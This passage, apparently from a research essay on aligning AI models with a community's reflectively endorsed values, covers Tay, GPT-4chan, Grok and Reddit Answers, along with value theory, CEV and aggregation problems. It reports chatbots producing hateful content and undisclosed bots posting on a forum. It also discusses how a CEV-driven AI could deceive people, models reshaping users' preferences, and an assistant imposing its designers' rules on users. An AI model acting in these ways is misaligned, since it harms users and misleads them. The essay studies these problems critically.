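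The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study, however, were about as politically mixed as those produced by the engagement ranking. The researchers had chosen a balanced set of posts, which may explain part of the difference. Milli and colleagues also asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked participants to decide what someone else's feed should contain and to explain why. People may be more willing to include opposing views when they think about what would be good for someone else.

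Similarly, if the programming forum's developers want to know which of two jokes regulars will find funnier, votes are probably better evidence than a survey. But to find out whether a beginner should be the target, they need to ask members how the forum ought to treat newcomers, because votes on the joke don't measure that.

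## What do the known failures of imitation prove?

Several AI systems have become notorious for repeating what people wrote online. They show that a model can copy people closely and still be unfit to talk to anyone, but they are weaker evidence about communities than they seem. Of the four systems below, only GPT-4chan was trained to write like the members of one particular community, and its developer says it did so very well.

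### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and promised it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic tweets, and Microsoft took it offline.

Tay's offensive tweets arose in at least two ways. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users, who could tell Tay to "repeat after me". Tay produced others without being told what to say. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay had apparently picked up some of its users' language, but it hadn't picked up a consistent set of opinions. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and also said it loved feminism.

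The people Tay learned from were not typical Twitter users. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, someone on 4chan had shared a link to Tay's account and encouraged others to flood it with abuse. Some of the attackers came from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Microsoft first described Tay's replies as "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". According to another report in the database, it later blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". It apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

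### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on posts from /pol/. He used 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of the board, according to Mellor (2022) in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*. Writing as ykilcher in *GPT-4chan*, the page that documents the model, he gave its intended use as reproducing text "according to the distribution of its input data", which is the objective of plain imitation.

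Kilcher called the model good "in a terrible sense" and thought it captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust of information. He then had undisclosed bots post its output on /pol/ about 30,000 times, until users noticed blank posts. The model had learned to produce these from people who posted only a picture.

Kilcher described the project as a prank and argued that nobody had documented any harm from it. The Gradient (2022) reports that people downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, disabled access.

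### Why GPT-4chan did well on a test of truthfulness

Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan beat GPT-J and OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, and joked that training on 4chan makes a model more truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A model trained on web text may have learned the popular wrong answer, such as that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis.

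On the multiple-choice version of the test, the models of the time did worse than random guessing because they tended to choose the misconceptions. Suppose a question has one true answer and three false ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while a model that has absorbed the misconception might be right 15% of the time. Damaging that model to make its choices more random would raise its score. GPT-4chan also did worse than random guessing, but by a smaller margin, and The Gradient suggests that fine-tuning had probably made it forget some misconceptions. Fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters might have raised the score even further.

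In the other version, the model writes its own answers. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and true statements about something else both pass. A reply that ignored the question and insulted the person asking could pass too, so they also measured whether answers were informative. Their best model was truthful 58% of the time but both truthful and informative only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a person. GPT-4chan may have scored well partly by going off topic.

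A later model, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, was made by training the newer Qwen 2.5 on a cleaned version of the same /pol/ data. Its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5. Its developers attribute this to conspiracy theories and satire in the data, but the model also got worse at most other tasks, including mathematics. After training on similar text, the earlier model's score rose and Yotsuba's fell, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the starting model.

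Even a reliable gain in truthfulness would be little evidence about a model's values. A model could answer correctly about whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis and still treat people with contempt. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) treats the score as a legitimate criticism of the benchmark, which seems to be the score's best use.

### Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. Its explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that a code update the night before had accidentally restored old instructions to the prompt that guides Grok's behaviour. The update was live for 16 hours.

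xAI tested Grok's instructions and identified three as responsible for the failure. One was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". Another was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. The third was to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI reported that the tone instruction had led Grok to stick to earlier posts in a thread, "including any unsavory posts", when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

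Grok was therefore imitating whoever had posted in the thread, possibly just a few people very unlike most users of X. The mechanism also differed from Tay's, because the instructions took effect at once and xAI could remove them without retraining the model.

Imitation may not explain everything Grok wrote. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, and the instruction about political correctness has nothing to do with copying users. The imitation explanation also comes from xAI, which has an interest in blaming a few stray lines of text. xAI changed more than the tone instruction. In its new instructions, it told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that posts on X are biased, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

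### Reddit Answers

Reddit Answers is a tool that answers questions using Reddit's posts. In October 2025 a moderator noticed it offering dangerous advice below a thread in r/FamilyMedicine, a forum about medical practice. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that, under the heading "Approaches to pain management without opioids", the tool suggested kratom, a herbal extract that can damage the liver. The tool also suggested heroin for chronic pain.

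A healthcare worker quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* found that the first post Reddit Answers cited urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom. The tool was passing on the content of real posts, not imitating a community's style. But the danger is similar, because someone's post about their own pain can become advice to a stranger.

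Moderators also lost control over what appeared in their forum. They could delete a member's post about kratom, but they could not turn the tool off or flag its answers, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*. Reddit later said it had updated the tool to address some of their concerns.

### Two complaints that need different remedies

Someone who objects to an imitation model might mean that it makes the members look crueller or more extreme than they are, or that it represents them accurately and what it represents is bad. Better data could resolve the first objection but would strengthen the second, because a more accurate model would be more objectionable.

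The first complaint applies to Tay and Grok. An organised group had spent a day trying to corrupt Tay on Twitter, and the Grok replies on X mirrored a single thread, so nobody could learn from either bot what its platform's users were like.

Critics of GPT-4chan mostly made the second complaint or objected to how Kilcher had used and released the model. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on Hugging Face, KCramer accepted training the model on 4chan and testing it, but not letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves", but she wanted restricted access and thought no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Vee notes that Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who organised a public statement against the deployment, also said there were legitimate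 scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text.

None of these critics argued that /pol/'s users were nicer than the model. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, argued that GPT-4chan had amplified and solidified the opinions in 4chan's echo chamber. His objection depends on the imitation being good, since the model could hardly have amplified those opinions by expressing different ones.

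Still, the evidence that GPT-4chan was accurate is thin, consisting mainly of Kilcher's impression and the fact that many users took its posts for a person's. KCramer tried the model on four harmless tweets and got offensive replies to three of them. By comparison, VICE News' *We analyzed more than 1 million comments on 4chan* (2019) found that about one in 15 posts on /pol/ contained a hate speech term. These figures don't show that the model was more offensive than /pol/, because four attempts are very few and a post can be vile without containing one of those terms. To find out, someone would need to compare the model's output with real posts using the same measure.

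### What the board's users value

There seems to be no direct evidence of what /pol/'s users value. Researchers have counted the board's slurs, links and images, but none of the work on GPT-4chan includes surveys of the board's users or interviews with them. Posters are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many people wrote the 134.5 million posts or whether a small group wrote most of them, as happens on many platforms.

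Anonymity also makes the posts harder to interpret. People who risk no damage to their reputation have less reason to hide unpopular views, so /pol/ might reveal sincere opinions that its users would conceal elsewhere, but they also have less reason to mean what they post. The people who attacked Tay were presumably trying to make Microsoft's chatbot say outrageous things, so their messages are poor evidence of what they believed. Kilcher listed trolling among the things his model had captured.

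Many users may sincerely hold the views they post, and some may want the board to be as it is. Others might be embarrassed by it or visit only to argue. GPT-4chan would write the same text in each case. It is therefore a clear example of a model copying objectionable discourse, but it doesn't show a model departing from its community's values, because nobody knows what those values are.

### Three explanations

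One explanation for these failures is that the communities were unusual. This fits GPT-4chan best, since few forums have as much open hatred as /pol/. XiaoIce, a chatbot similar to Tay that Microsoft released in China in 2014, offers some support. Millions of people used it, and some coverage called it "nicer" or "kinder" than Tay, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. The comparison is loose, because the two bots had different users in different countries, and these accounts describe no comparable organised attack on XiaoIce.

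Kim and colleagues, who treat Tay as a typical failure of "mimetic" alignment, also describe a robot wheelchair that learned to move through crowds by watching pedestrians and, like them, kept right. They suggest that on a crowded New York street, the same method might produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people. They don't count the original wheelchair as a success for pure imitation, because its designers had chosen a setting where people behaved well.

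A second explanation is that the text came from a biased sample of members. This fits Tay and Grok, where a few hostile people could largely determine the output. It may also apply to GPT-4chan, but nobody can tell without knowing who wrote the posts and who only read them.

The third is that imitation itself is at fault, even with a decent community and a fair sample. The best evidence comes from TruthfulQA, which found that larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones, even though larger models are generally better at predicting text. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so the wording probably wasn't the main problem. Getting better at imitation seems to have made these models more likely to repeat people's mistakes. Lin and colleagues concluded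 that training with other objectives was more promising than just making models larger.

This finding concerns 2021 models and questions chosen to mislead them. It shows that better imitation can make a model worse in some respects, but not that imitation usually produces bad results. The famous cases can't show that either, because they became famous for their failures, and a model that copied a courteous gardening forum would probably never have made the news.

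### What each explanation predicts for r/AskHistorians

r/AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where people ask questions about history, is a useful test because its moderators remove posts that break detailed rules. The American Historical Association describes volunteers enforcing "strict standards of scholarly rigor and civility" on a forum that had more than 400,000 subscribers at the time. In a talk, the AskHistorians moderators explained that their strictness came out of a struggle to create a diverse and inclusive space.

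The forum's strict moderation was partly a response to users upvoting and spreading Holocaust denial and other hateful myths, which moderators saw as the forum grew, according to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023). The rules therefore don't simply record what was already popular, and a model trained on votes alone might have learned to repeat the myths. Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, presents the forum as an example of how to combat misinformation by building trust in academic methods.

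Moderation changes what an imitation model learns. If q(y | x) is the share of all replies to question x that read y, and a(y | x) is the chance that moderators leave such a reply in place, then its share of the surviving replies is

q′(y | x) = q(y | x) a(y | x) / Σ q(z | x) a(z | x)

where the sum covers every reply z that people post. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are sound, and the moderators keep all of those but miss five of the 70 bad ones. Sound replies then make up 30 of the 35 that survive, or 86%. A model that imitated the surviving replies perfectly would write sound ones 86% of the time instead of 30%. This works only if developers collect the archive after the moderators have done their work.

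If the failures occurred because the imitated communities were unusual, a model trained on r/AskHistorians should avoid most of them. It should write long, civil answers and rarely repeat hateful myths. Gerard and Volkova's results are weakly consistent with this, since a reply's resemblance to replies in similar threads predicted its votes best on r/AskHistorians. But it predicted votes almost as well on r/askhr, and even on a moderated forum, votes don't necessarily reflect the values members endorse.

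If a biased sample is the main problem, the model should write good history but still miss what many members want. Moderation can't add replies that nobody posted, so the archive would mostly reflect the people who can write answers that meet the rules, along with the judgement of about 34 moderators. Many other subscribers may only read, and they might want shorter explanations or a more welcoming response to naive questions. The model would have little opportunity to learn this. But people who dislike the rules can easily go elsewhere, so those who stay may endorse the rules more than members of other forums endorse theirs.

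If imitation itself is at fault, the model's answers should look right but be less reliable than the ones it learned from. Moderation should reduce errors copied from popular misconceptions, but do less about errors that come from not knowing enough. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 being asked for 1241 × 123 and answering 14,812, which nobody had taught it. The correct answer is 152,643. A model could similarly learn how a historian cites an archive and then cite a document that doesn't exist.

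A model trained on a forum's posts might also answer questions that members would leave alone. When nobody on the forum knows enough to reply, the thread contains no answer to train on, so the training data includes many examples of answering and none of deciding not to, unless developers add them. The forum's answers are reliable partly because people hold back and because moderators check what they post. A model trained only on the surviving text neither holds back nor checks its answers.

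An experiment could help separate these explanations. Moderators could judge a mixture of human and generated answers without knowing which is which, historians could check every reference, and ordinary readers could say which answers they want the forum to give. If the moderators liked generated answers that cited nonexistent documents, that would count against imitation itself. If the references were sound but readers wanted something else, the sample would be more likely to be the problem.

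## What does it mean for members to endorse a value on reflection?

Members endorse a value on reflection if they would still hold it after learning more facts, considering objections and thinking further. Philosophers disagree about how much information and thought this requires, and about why the conclusions of an imaginary, better-informed version of a person should count for the real one. Members of a community may also keep disagreeing with each other however long they reflect.

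### One person with conflicting wishes

Suppose Nadia, a regular on the programming forum, enjoys cruel jokes about beginners. She upvotes them and sometimes writes one, but she also wishes the forum were kinder.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, or desires to do something, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. In a 1971 passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he called the ability to form second-order desires "peculiarly characteristic of humans". Nadia has a second-order desire if she wishes she didn't enjoy the jokes. Wanting a kinder forum is different, because she might be happy with her sense of humour and still want a rule against using it on beginners, much as someone who enjoys driving fast can support speed limits.

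Even if Nadia wishes she had different tastes, it isn't obvious why that wish should override the tastes she has. Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, discusses a similar case in *On the limits of idealized values*. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Carlsmith asks why her wish should have authority over the desire, since both are just desires. Nadia's wish to be kinder might be less sincere than her taste for the jokes, if she has it only because her friends disapprove of them. Frankfurt later gave more weight to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire.

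In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together, without automatically favouring either. Nadia might judge that a joke comparing a beginner's endless loop to a space heater was harmless, but also hold the principle that nobody should humiliate people for what they don't know. To reconcile them, she could allow teasing when the target can laugh along. She might then realise that a newcomer can't tell teasing from contempt, and give up the joke. But she could also keep the joke and weaken the principle. Carlsmith points out that the method doesn't fix how much weight a simple principle should get against a strong intuition.

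Ideal-advisor theories start from the fact that people often want things out of ignorance. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author on the discussion site LessWrong, someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, when it actually contains bleach. It seems natural to ask what the person would want if they knew everything relevant, but a fully informed person would not want to look up when a film starts, which the actual person may need to do.

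Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. He imagined giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge, which turns A into A+. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want" (quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*), rather than what A+ wants for himself. Nadia+ would know which beginners gave up programming after regulars mocked them, and could imagine how they felt. She would also know how much Nadia enjoys joking with the other regulars after work. She might advise Nadia to keep the jokes but leave beginners out of them.

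But this account is about what is good for Nadia. If mocking beginners does her no harm, Nadia+ might see no reason for her to stop. To learn what Nadia would endorse for the forum, someone has to ask how she would want it to treat everyone, not just what would make her own life go well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account struggles to achieve all its aims even as an account of a person's own good.

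### Can an ideal self speak for the actual one?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One problem is that a person has many possible ideal selves. The fully informed Nadia of today may give different advice from the fully informed Nadia of twenty years from now, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

Sobel also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent them from judging another fairly. To compare life as the forum's cruellest wit with life as its most patient teacher, an adviser might have to live the first, forget it, live the second and then recover both sets of memories. But remembering a life may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to near-perfection might also decide that ordinary Nadia would be better off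 dead.

crazy88 and the co-author reply to most of this with a "parliament". They imagine simulating many versions of a person, each of whom has developed from a different starting time or along a different path, and letting them vote and trade. This gives the many voices a way to reach a decision, and no single version has to live every life. The two writers concede that no member of the parliament could compare all the lives, and that a careless choice of members could produce "a vote by the mad". A reader also asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between them.

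Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied further in the comments on that post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He suspected that the adviser prefers death because of a common human bias. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser used to a better life sees an ordinary one as a terrible loss. An adviser without that bias wouldn't. He also doubted that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it, because a heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea. Similarly, if a year among people who reward cruelty taught Nadia to love cruelty, that wouldn't show that she had been missing something.

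Connie Rosati's objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review, apply closely to the forum. She considers someone who freely points out their friends' faults. An ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel. But a person who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. Anyone able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside might have no stable personality left, and so no basis for preferring either.

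Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. An adviser who knew everything the actual person is capable of knowing would be much less of a stranger to that person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what already motivates a person. This helps with Nadia, whose wish for kindness is her own, but not with a member who has no such wish.

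Carlsmith takes the worry about strangers further by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers incomprehensible patterns of light to a world of happy puppies. The result of more ordinary reflection could also depend on the order in which someone reads and experiences things. If a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, there may be no neutral way to tell whether they have gained an insight or lost their judgement. But Carlsmith allows that many possible versions of a person could agree on a great deal, even if none of them is authoritative.

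That limited agreement may be enough for a forum. An afternoon of thought, some facts about why newcomers leave, and a conversation with one of them might be enough to show whether Nadia would stand by mocking a beginner who then gave up programming. Answering that question doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

### How endorsement became a target for AI

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied these ideas to AI. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from the volition of all humankind, meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they hope to be. If people's extrapolated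 wishes favoured some other arrangement, the AI would replace itself.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an extreme version of Nadia's case. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

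Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the actual person. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is self-contradiction. Nadia would show it if she complained about cruelty whenever the jokes appeared and about boredom whenever they stopped. High distance or spread should weaken the case for steering people towards something much more than it weakens the case for preventing something they would regret. On the forum, this would make it easier to justify stopping a model from mocking beginners than having it promote an ideal members have never heard of.

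In this scheme, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He had second thoughts before publishing and came to see these rules as better suited to a world people might choose to live in than to the AI's starting procedure.

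A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the proposal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it. crazy88 and the co-author add that the proposal is a method for finding out what people value, not a definition of value, so it can tolerate some errors that would be fatal to Railton's theory. But *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down", so the AI would deceive people if their idealised selves would approve of a benevolent deception. The paper would instead require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as a minimum that no extrapolated wish could override.

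Gabriel's broader list of six possible targets shows which ones involve reflection. The table applies his definitions to a model that replies on Nadia's behalf.

| Target | What the model would do | Difficulty in Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | She asks for the funniest reply and gets one that humiliates a beginner |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | She may mean to be cruel |
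| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Her votes favour the cruel jokes |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Someone has to work out what that is |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It may be best for her to leave the forum |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | She and society may define it differently |

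*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists further problems with revealed preferences, taken from Gabriel's paper. People prefer some things that harm them, have preferences about how others should behave, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. For example, a beginner who expects mockery may come to prefer not asking questions.

Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which he co-wrote, argues that people must agree on those values collectively to keep some from imposing their views on the rest. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises his definition of values as too vague to put into practice. The 2024 paper defines values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. When someone answers a beginner's question, one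 such criterion might be whether the reply respects the person asking. Researchers can ask members about a criterion like that, whereas "do what is morally right" gives them little to ask about.

The best-known criticism of aligning AI with preferences is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), which opposes what it calls the "preferentist" view. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises that view as assuming that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a relevant stake. A model that answers beginners' questions would then have to meet the standards for a good forum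 helper, even if Nadia preferred it to act like a comedian.

Later work builds on this critique. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts that people who rate a model's replies are usually judging whether each is good of its kind, not reporting what they personally want. It adds that training relies on those judgements as they stood when collected, while users and the world keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI. A model could then satisfy its users by changing what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise holds that people form preferences through reflection, so asking people about a preference can help create it.

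Stakeholders still bring their preferences to the negotiation over role-based standards. But they have to defend a standard to others who must live with it, whereas they can upvote something without defending their choice to anyone.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

A developer can't avoid these debates just by watching what Nadia does, however long they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's preferences without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each possible action, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

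Suppose Nadia always mocks beginners in public threads and always helps them in private messages. At least four explanations fit perfectly.

| What Nadia values | How she makes decisions |
|---|---|
| Mocking in public and helping in private | She always chooses what she values most |
| Helping in public and mocking in private | She always chooses what she values least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |
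| Helping everywhere | She chooses what she values, except that an audience tempts her to show off |

More observations won't help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every thread. Any goal R can fit the behaviour π, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. Exactly opposite goals can also fit the same behaviour. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), because the planner −p treats every score as its negative and so acts on −R exactly as p acts on R.

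When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. We can compute the behaviour from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three explanations in the table need only a line or two of code beyond a description of what Nadia does, so they are about as simple as possible. An explanation and its exact opposite also have nearly the same length, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. These results hold for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly.

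The fourth explanation is the one most people would find plausible. The researchers argue, but don't prove, that such explanations are more complex than the absurd ones because they have to specify how strongly each bias affects a person and when. If so, preferring simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A system that pursues the wrong goal may do at least half as badly as the worst case.

People can still judge one another's motives, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Many methods for inferring values from behaviour assume that, apart from random slips, people choose what they value. Nadia's lapses are systematic, so under that assumption we would conclude that she values public mockery.

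Asking Nadia what she values doesn't get around the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. A developer who believes her when she calmly says she wants a kinder forum is assuming that calm statements are better evidence of her values than votes cast for a laugh. This assumption seems reasonable, but her behaviour doesn't prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. It is therefore better for developers to state such assumptions where members can dispute them than to leave them hidden in a training method.

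### When reasonable members add up to an unreasonable group

Even if everyone on the forum has reflected and holds consistent views, the group's majority views can still contradict one another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that the forum should ban mockery if, and only if, mockery drives beginners away and the forum has a duty to keep them.

| Member | Does mockery drive beginners away? | Does the forum have a duty to keep them? | Should it ban mockery? |
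|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for a ban but rejects the ban, a result known as the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of members' views, treats members equally, and decides each question by the same rule, based only on members' answers to that question.

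A developer who surveyed members about the reasons would build a model that never mocks beginners, while one who surveyed them about the ban itself might build a model that does. But surveying members about the reasons isn't always safer. Suppose a ban has a third condition, that moderators could enforce it fairly, and each of the three members rejects a different condition. Each condition then has a two-thirds majority, so a vote on the conditions would produce a ban that all three members oppose.

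List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the conflict disappears when members' views line up in a suitable way. If Chloe came to doubt the duty to keep beginners, she would answer no to everything, Ana would still answer yes to everything, and Ben would fall between them. The majority would then accept that mockery drives beginners away but reject both the duty and the ban, which is consistent. Discussion might align members' views in this way, but it could also leave them as divided as before.

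In one sense, a community can have values beyond its members'. A forum may have to adopt a position that most members reject to keep its rules consistent, and its founding purpose can outlast everyone who agreed to it. But these commitments exist because people made them and continue to accept them. They don't give the forum interests of its own that could outweigh those of the people who use it.

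### Whose reflection counts?

A forum also has to decide whose views to count. Suppose it has 1,000 current members and 200 former members who still have an opinion on the ban, and all of them have reflected on it.

| Group | Number of people | Number who support a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 10 | 4 |
| Other posters | 290 | 120 |
| Lurkers | 700 | 420 |
| Former members | 200 | 150 |

Among people who post, including moderators, 41% support the ban. Support is 54% if all current members count equally, and 58% if former members are included too. It is 47% if moderators, other posters and lurkers each get a third of the weight. Everyone's values are the same in all four calculations, but the ban passes only in the second and third.

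Moderators have a claim to extra influence over rules they would have to enforce, and they see abuse that they delete before others can read it. But they also benefit from rules that protect their own authority, and surveys have found that they want a smaller increase in democracy than other members. Lurkers may know less about how the forum works, but they would read most of the model's replies. If influence should depend on how much a decision affects someone, there is little reason to give lurkers less than posters, though it may be reasonable to give less to people who visited only once.

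Former members are a harder case because they no longer have to live with the result, but some left because of the very problem under discussion. One solution is for current members to hear why people left before deciding, without giving a vote to former members, who may never visit the forum again. This is not enough if regulars drove out a whole group of people who would return to a kinder forum, because those people still have a stake in the decision.

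Yudkowsky faced the same problem on a larger scale. He proposed starting with all existing people and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. A forum could similarly start with a broad group and let it set the final weights. But the first group still influences who is included later, and Yudkowsky admits that handing a decision to humanity "is still a decision".

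### The charge of paternalism

Appealing to what members would endorse on reflection makes it dangerously easy to overrule them. Nobody can ask the hypothetical, more reflective Nadia what she thinks. If the actual Nadia objects to the model, its designers can reply that she hasn't reflected enough. If she reflects and still objects, they can reply that she needs more facts, so nothing she says could count against them. The designers also choose which facts she hears and when reflection stops. A company that wants a forum to please advertisers might sincerely conclude that its members value exactly the tone advertisers like.

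When a company says it has banned mockery because it dislikes mockery, it is at least being honest, and members can argue with it. If it claims instead to be carrying out their own deeper wishes, it denies that there is any disagreement to discuss.

Members' later approval of the model doesn't answer the charge. After a year of reading its replies, they may approve because it has changed them, which is the danger *Constructive Alignment* describes. Carlsmith makes the same point about idealisation in general, writing that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips, for example, may sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

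A model can also impose its designers' values on people who never accept them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. The paper argues that designers could coerce users indirectly in this way, though whether they do depends on the circumstances. On a forum, it presumably matters whether members can ignore the model, switch it off or use another one. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing, acknowledges that it is unclear who has the standing to define flourishing and who would be accountable if such a system failed.

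Yudkowsky anticipated part of the objection. He thought that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", they should accept that answer. He made an exception for superintelligent AI because he thought a genie that warns someone and then grants their fatal wish is hardly better than a murderer. A forum model lacks a superintelligence's power and knowledge, so it should follow the everyday rule.

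To follow that rule, designers must treat a claim about what members would endorse as a prediction that actual members can reject. They could publish the facts and arguments they relied on, let critics of the proposal choose some of them, and give members a binding vote before the model goes live and again later. Yudkowsky considered something similar for his own proposal, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. In a forum, it is better to give the veto to the members, since they would have to live with the result.

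Safeguards also have to cover the people who run the system. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to the charge that powerful third parties could manipulate people through AI advisers built around their aspirations. He argues that his design should prevent this if developers honour it. But a developer who stands to gain from manipulation may not honour it. Members would be better protected if someone independent of the company could check how the model was trained.

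Designers don't avoid paternalism by refusing to consider what members would endorse, either. A designer who trains on votes still chooses whose votes to count, and decides to give a quick laugh more weight than what members would want on reflection.

The hardest case for serving members' endorsed values is one where Nadia's forum hears from the beginners it has mocked, thinks it over and votes to keep mocking them. A model that served those values would then be cruel to newcomers. Designers could reasonably refuse to build it because newcomers have a stake too, or because some treatment is wrong whoever endorses it. But they should give that as their reason rather than claim the members secretly agree with them.

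## How can a community's endorsed values be found out and built into a model?

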